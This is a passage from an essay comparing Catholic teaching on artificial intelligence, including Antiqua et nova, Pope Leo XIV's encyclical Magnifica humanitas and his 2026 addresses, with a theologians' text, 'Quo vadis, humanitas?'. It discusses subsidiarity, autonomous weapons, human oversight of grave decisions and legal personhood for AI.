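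*Antiqua et nova* relies on subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that a larger body should leave to a smaller one whatever the smaller one can do properly. Paragraph 110 gives users, families, companies, governments and international organisations each a part at their own level. The note also calls for laws that hold every legal entity accountable for its use of AI (paragraph 46) and regulators who watch for excessive surveillance (paragraph 93). Subsidiarity suits a question such as how much a child should talk to a chatbot, but it gives little reason to leave competition between AI companies to families or even single countries, because neither can control it.

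Both texts make practical proposals, but they explain the problem much as the theologians do. The Vatican calls the challenges of a technological society "ultimately spiritual", and Leo describes the challenge as "not technological, but anthropological". The theologians' silence about regulation is therefore unlikely to be a disagreement with the popes. The shared diagnosis is weak, though, because an engineer may understand what a human being is and still not know how to make a model follow its instructions.

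### *Magnifica humanitas* and after

Leo presented his encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, subtitled "On Safeguarding the Human Person in the Time of Artificial Intelligence", on 25 May 2026. The encyclical carries more authority than the other statements compared here. Its notes cite "Quo vadis, humanitas?", but that doesn't show that the warning in paragraph 39 influenced the pope, who had written about manipulation at greater length in January.

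Pope Leo XIV has described other influences on the encyclical. The Catholic Weekly's *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026), an OSV News report, says he consulted scientists, engineers, policymakers, educators and parents. Some industry leaders, whom he called "very troubling voices", warned him of autonomous weapons beyond effective human governance. These conversations convinced him that AI "needs to be disarmed". In July, the Vatican sent a message on his behalf to AI for Good, a United Nations summit. It quoted his press conference speech on two further concerns, the misuse of algorithms and "the loss of human agency in critical areas".

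Both the pope and the theologians fear that something will become ungovernable, but the pope specifies autonomous weapons. "Quo vadis, humanitas?" lists the military in paragraph 39 as one of four areas in which events are speeding up. An autonomous weapon is a definite object, so a government can ask who is able to stop it and how quickly. The phrase "human agency in critical areas" is closer to paragraph 40, which describes people handing over decisions to software one at a time, than to the idea of a whole society slipping out of control.

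"Disarmed" also implies that somebody should act, whereas "social control and the risk of manipulation increase" only describes a trend. For weapons, the action is fairly clear. States could agree to ban those that choose their own human targets, as Francis had urged. What disarming a general-purpose model would involve is much less clear. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software for the hospital to repair can also find it for a criminal to exploit. A developer can restrict access or train the model to refuse some requests, but can't simply remove the harmful ability and keep the useful one.

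In *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) thanked a "Mr Olah" for coming, presumably Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and accepted his invitation "to walk together" in the name of the Church. *Quo vadis, humanitas?*, by contrast, names no company. The obvious drawback of the pope's approach is that a company racing to build more powerful AI gains some respectability from appearing beside him. On the other hand, insiders know things about unreleased models that outsiders can't find out, and the pope credits conversations with industry leaders for his strongest conclusion. The arrangement will be easier to defend if he is as willing to criticise the company as to listen to it.

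In August, Leo XIV (2026) spoke to Catholic lawmakers about human dignity and AI, the theme of their meeting. In *Address to Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network*, he called this theme, which was subtitled "Challenges, Chances and Control", "one of the defining questions of our age". Legislators are a more useful audience for a warning about control than readers of theology, since they can change what companies and police forces are allowed to do.

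The pope went further in his remarks to AI scientists on 30 October. Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (October 2026) that he wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to stay under human oversight. This rule covers the gravest items on the theologians' list in paragraph 40, about which they had expressed only doubts. He also said that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. Companies are already legal persons, and the law protects their shareholders from most of their debts. A developer might like similar protection from liability for harm done by its AI, although a defender of legal personhood might answer that courts can still punish a company's directors.

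He told the scientists that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, and that the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. The theologians had asked for such institutions in paragraph 94, but to protect land, water and air. The closest existing example of such an institution for AI is probably the European Commission, but its powers under the AI Act don't cover military systems, including the autonomous weapons that troubled the pope in May.
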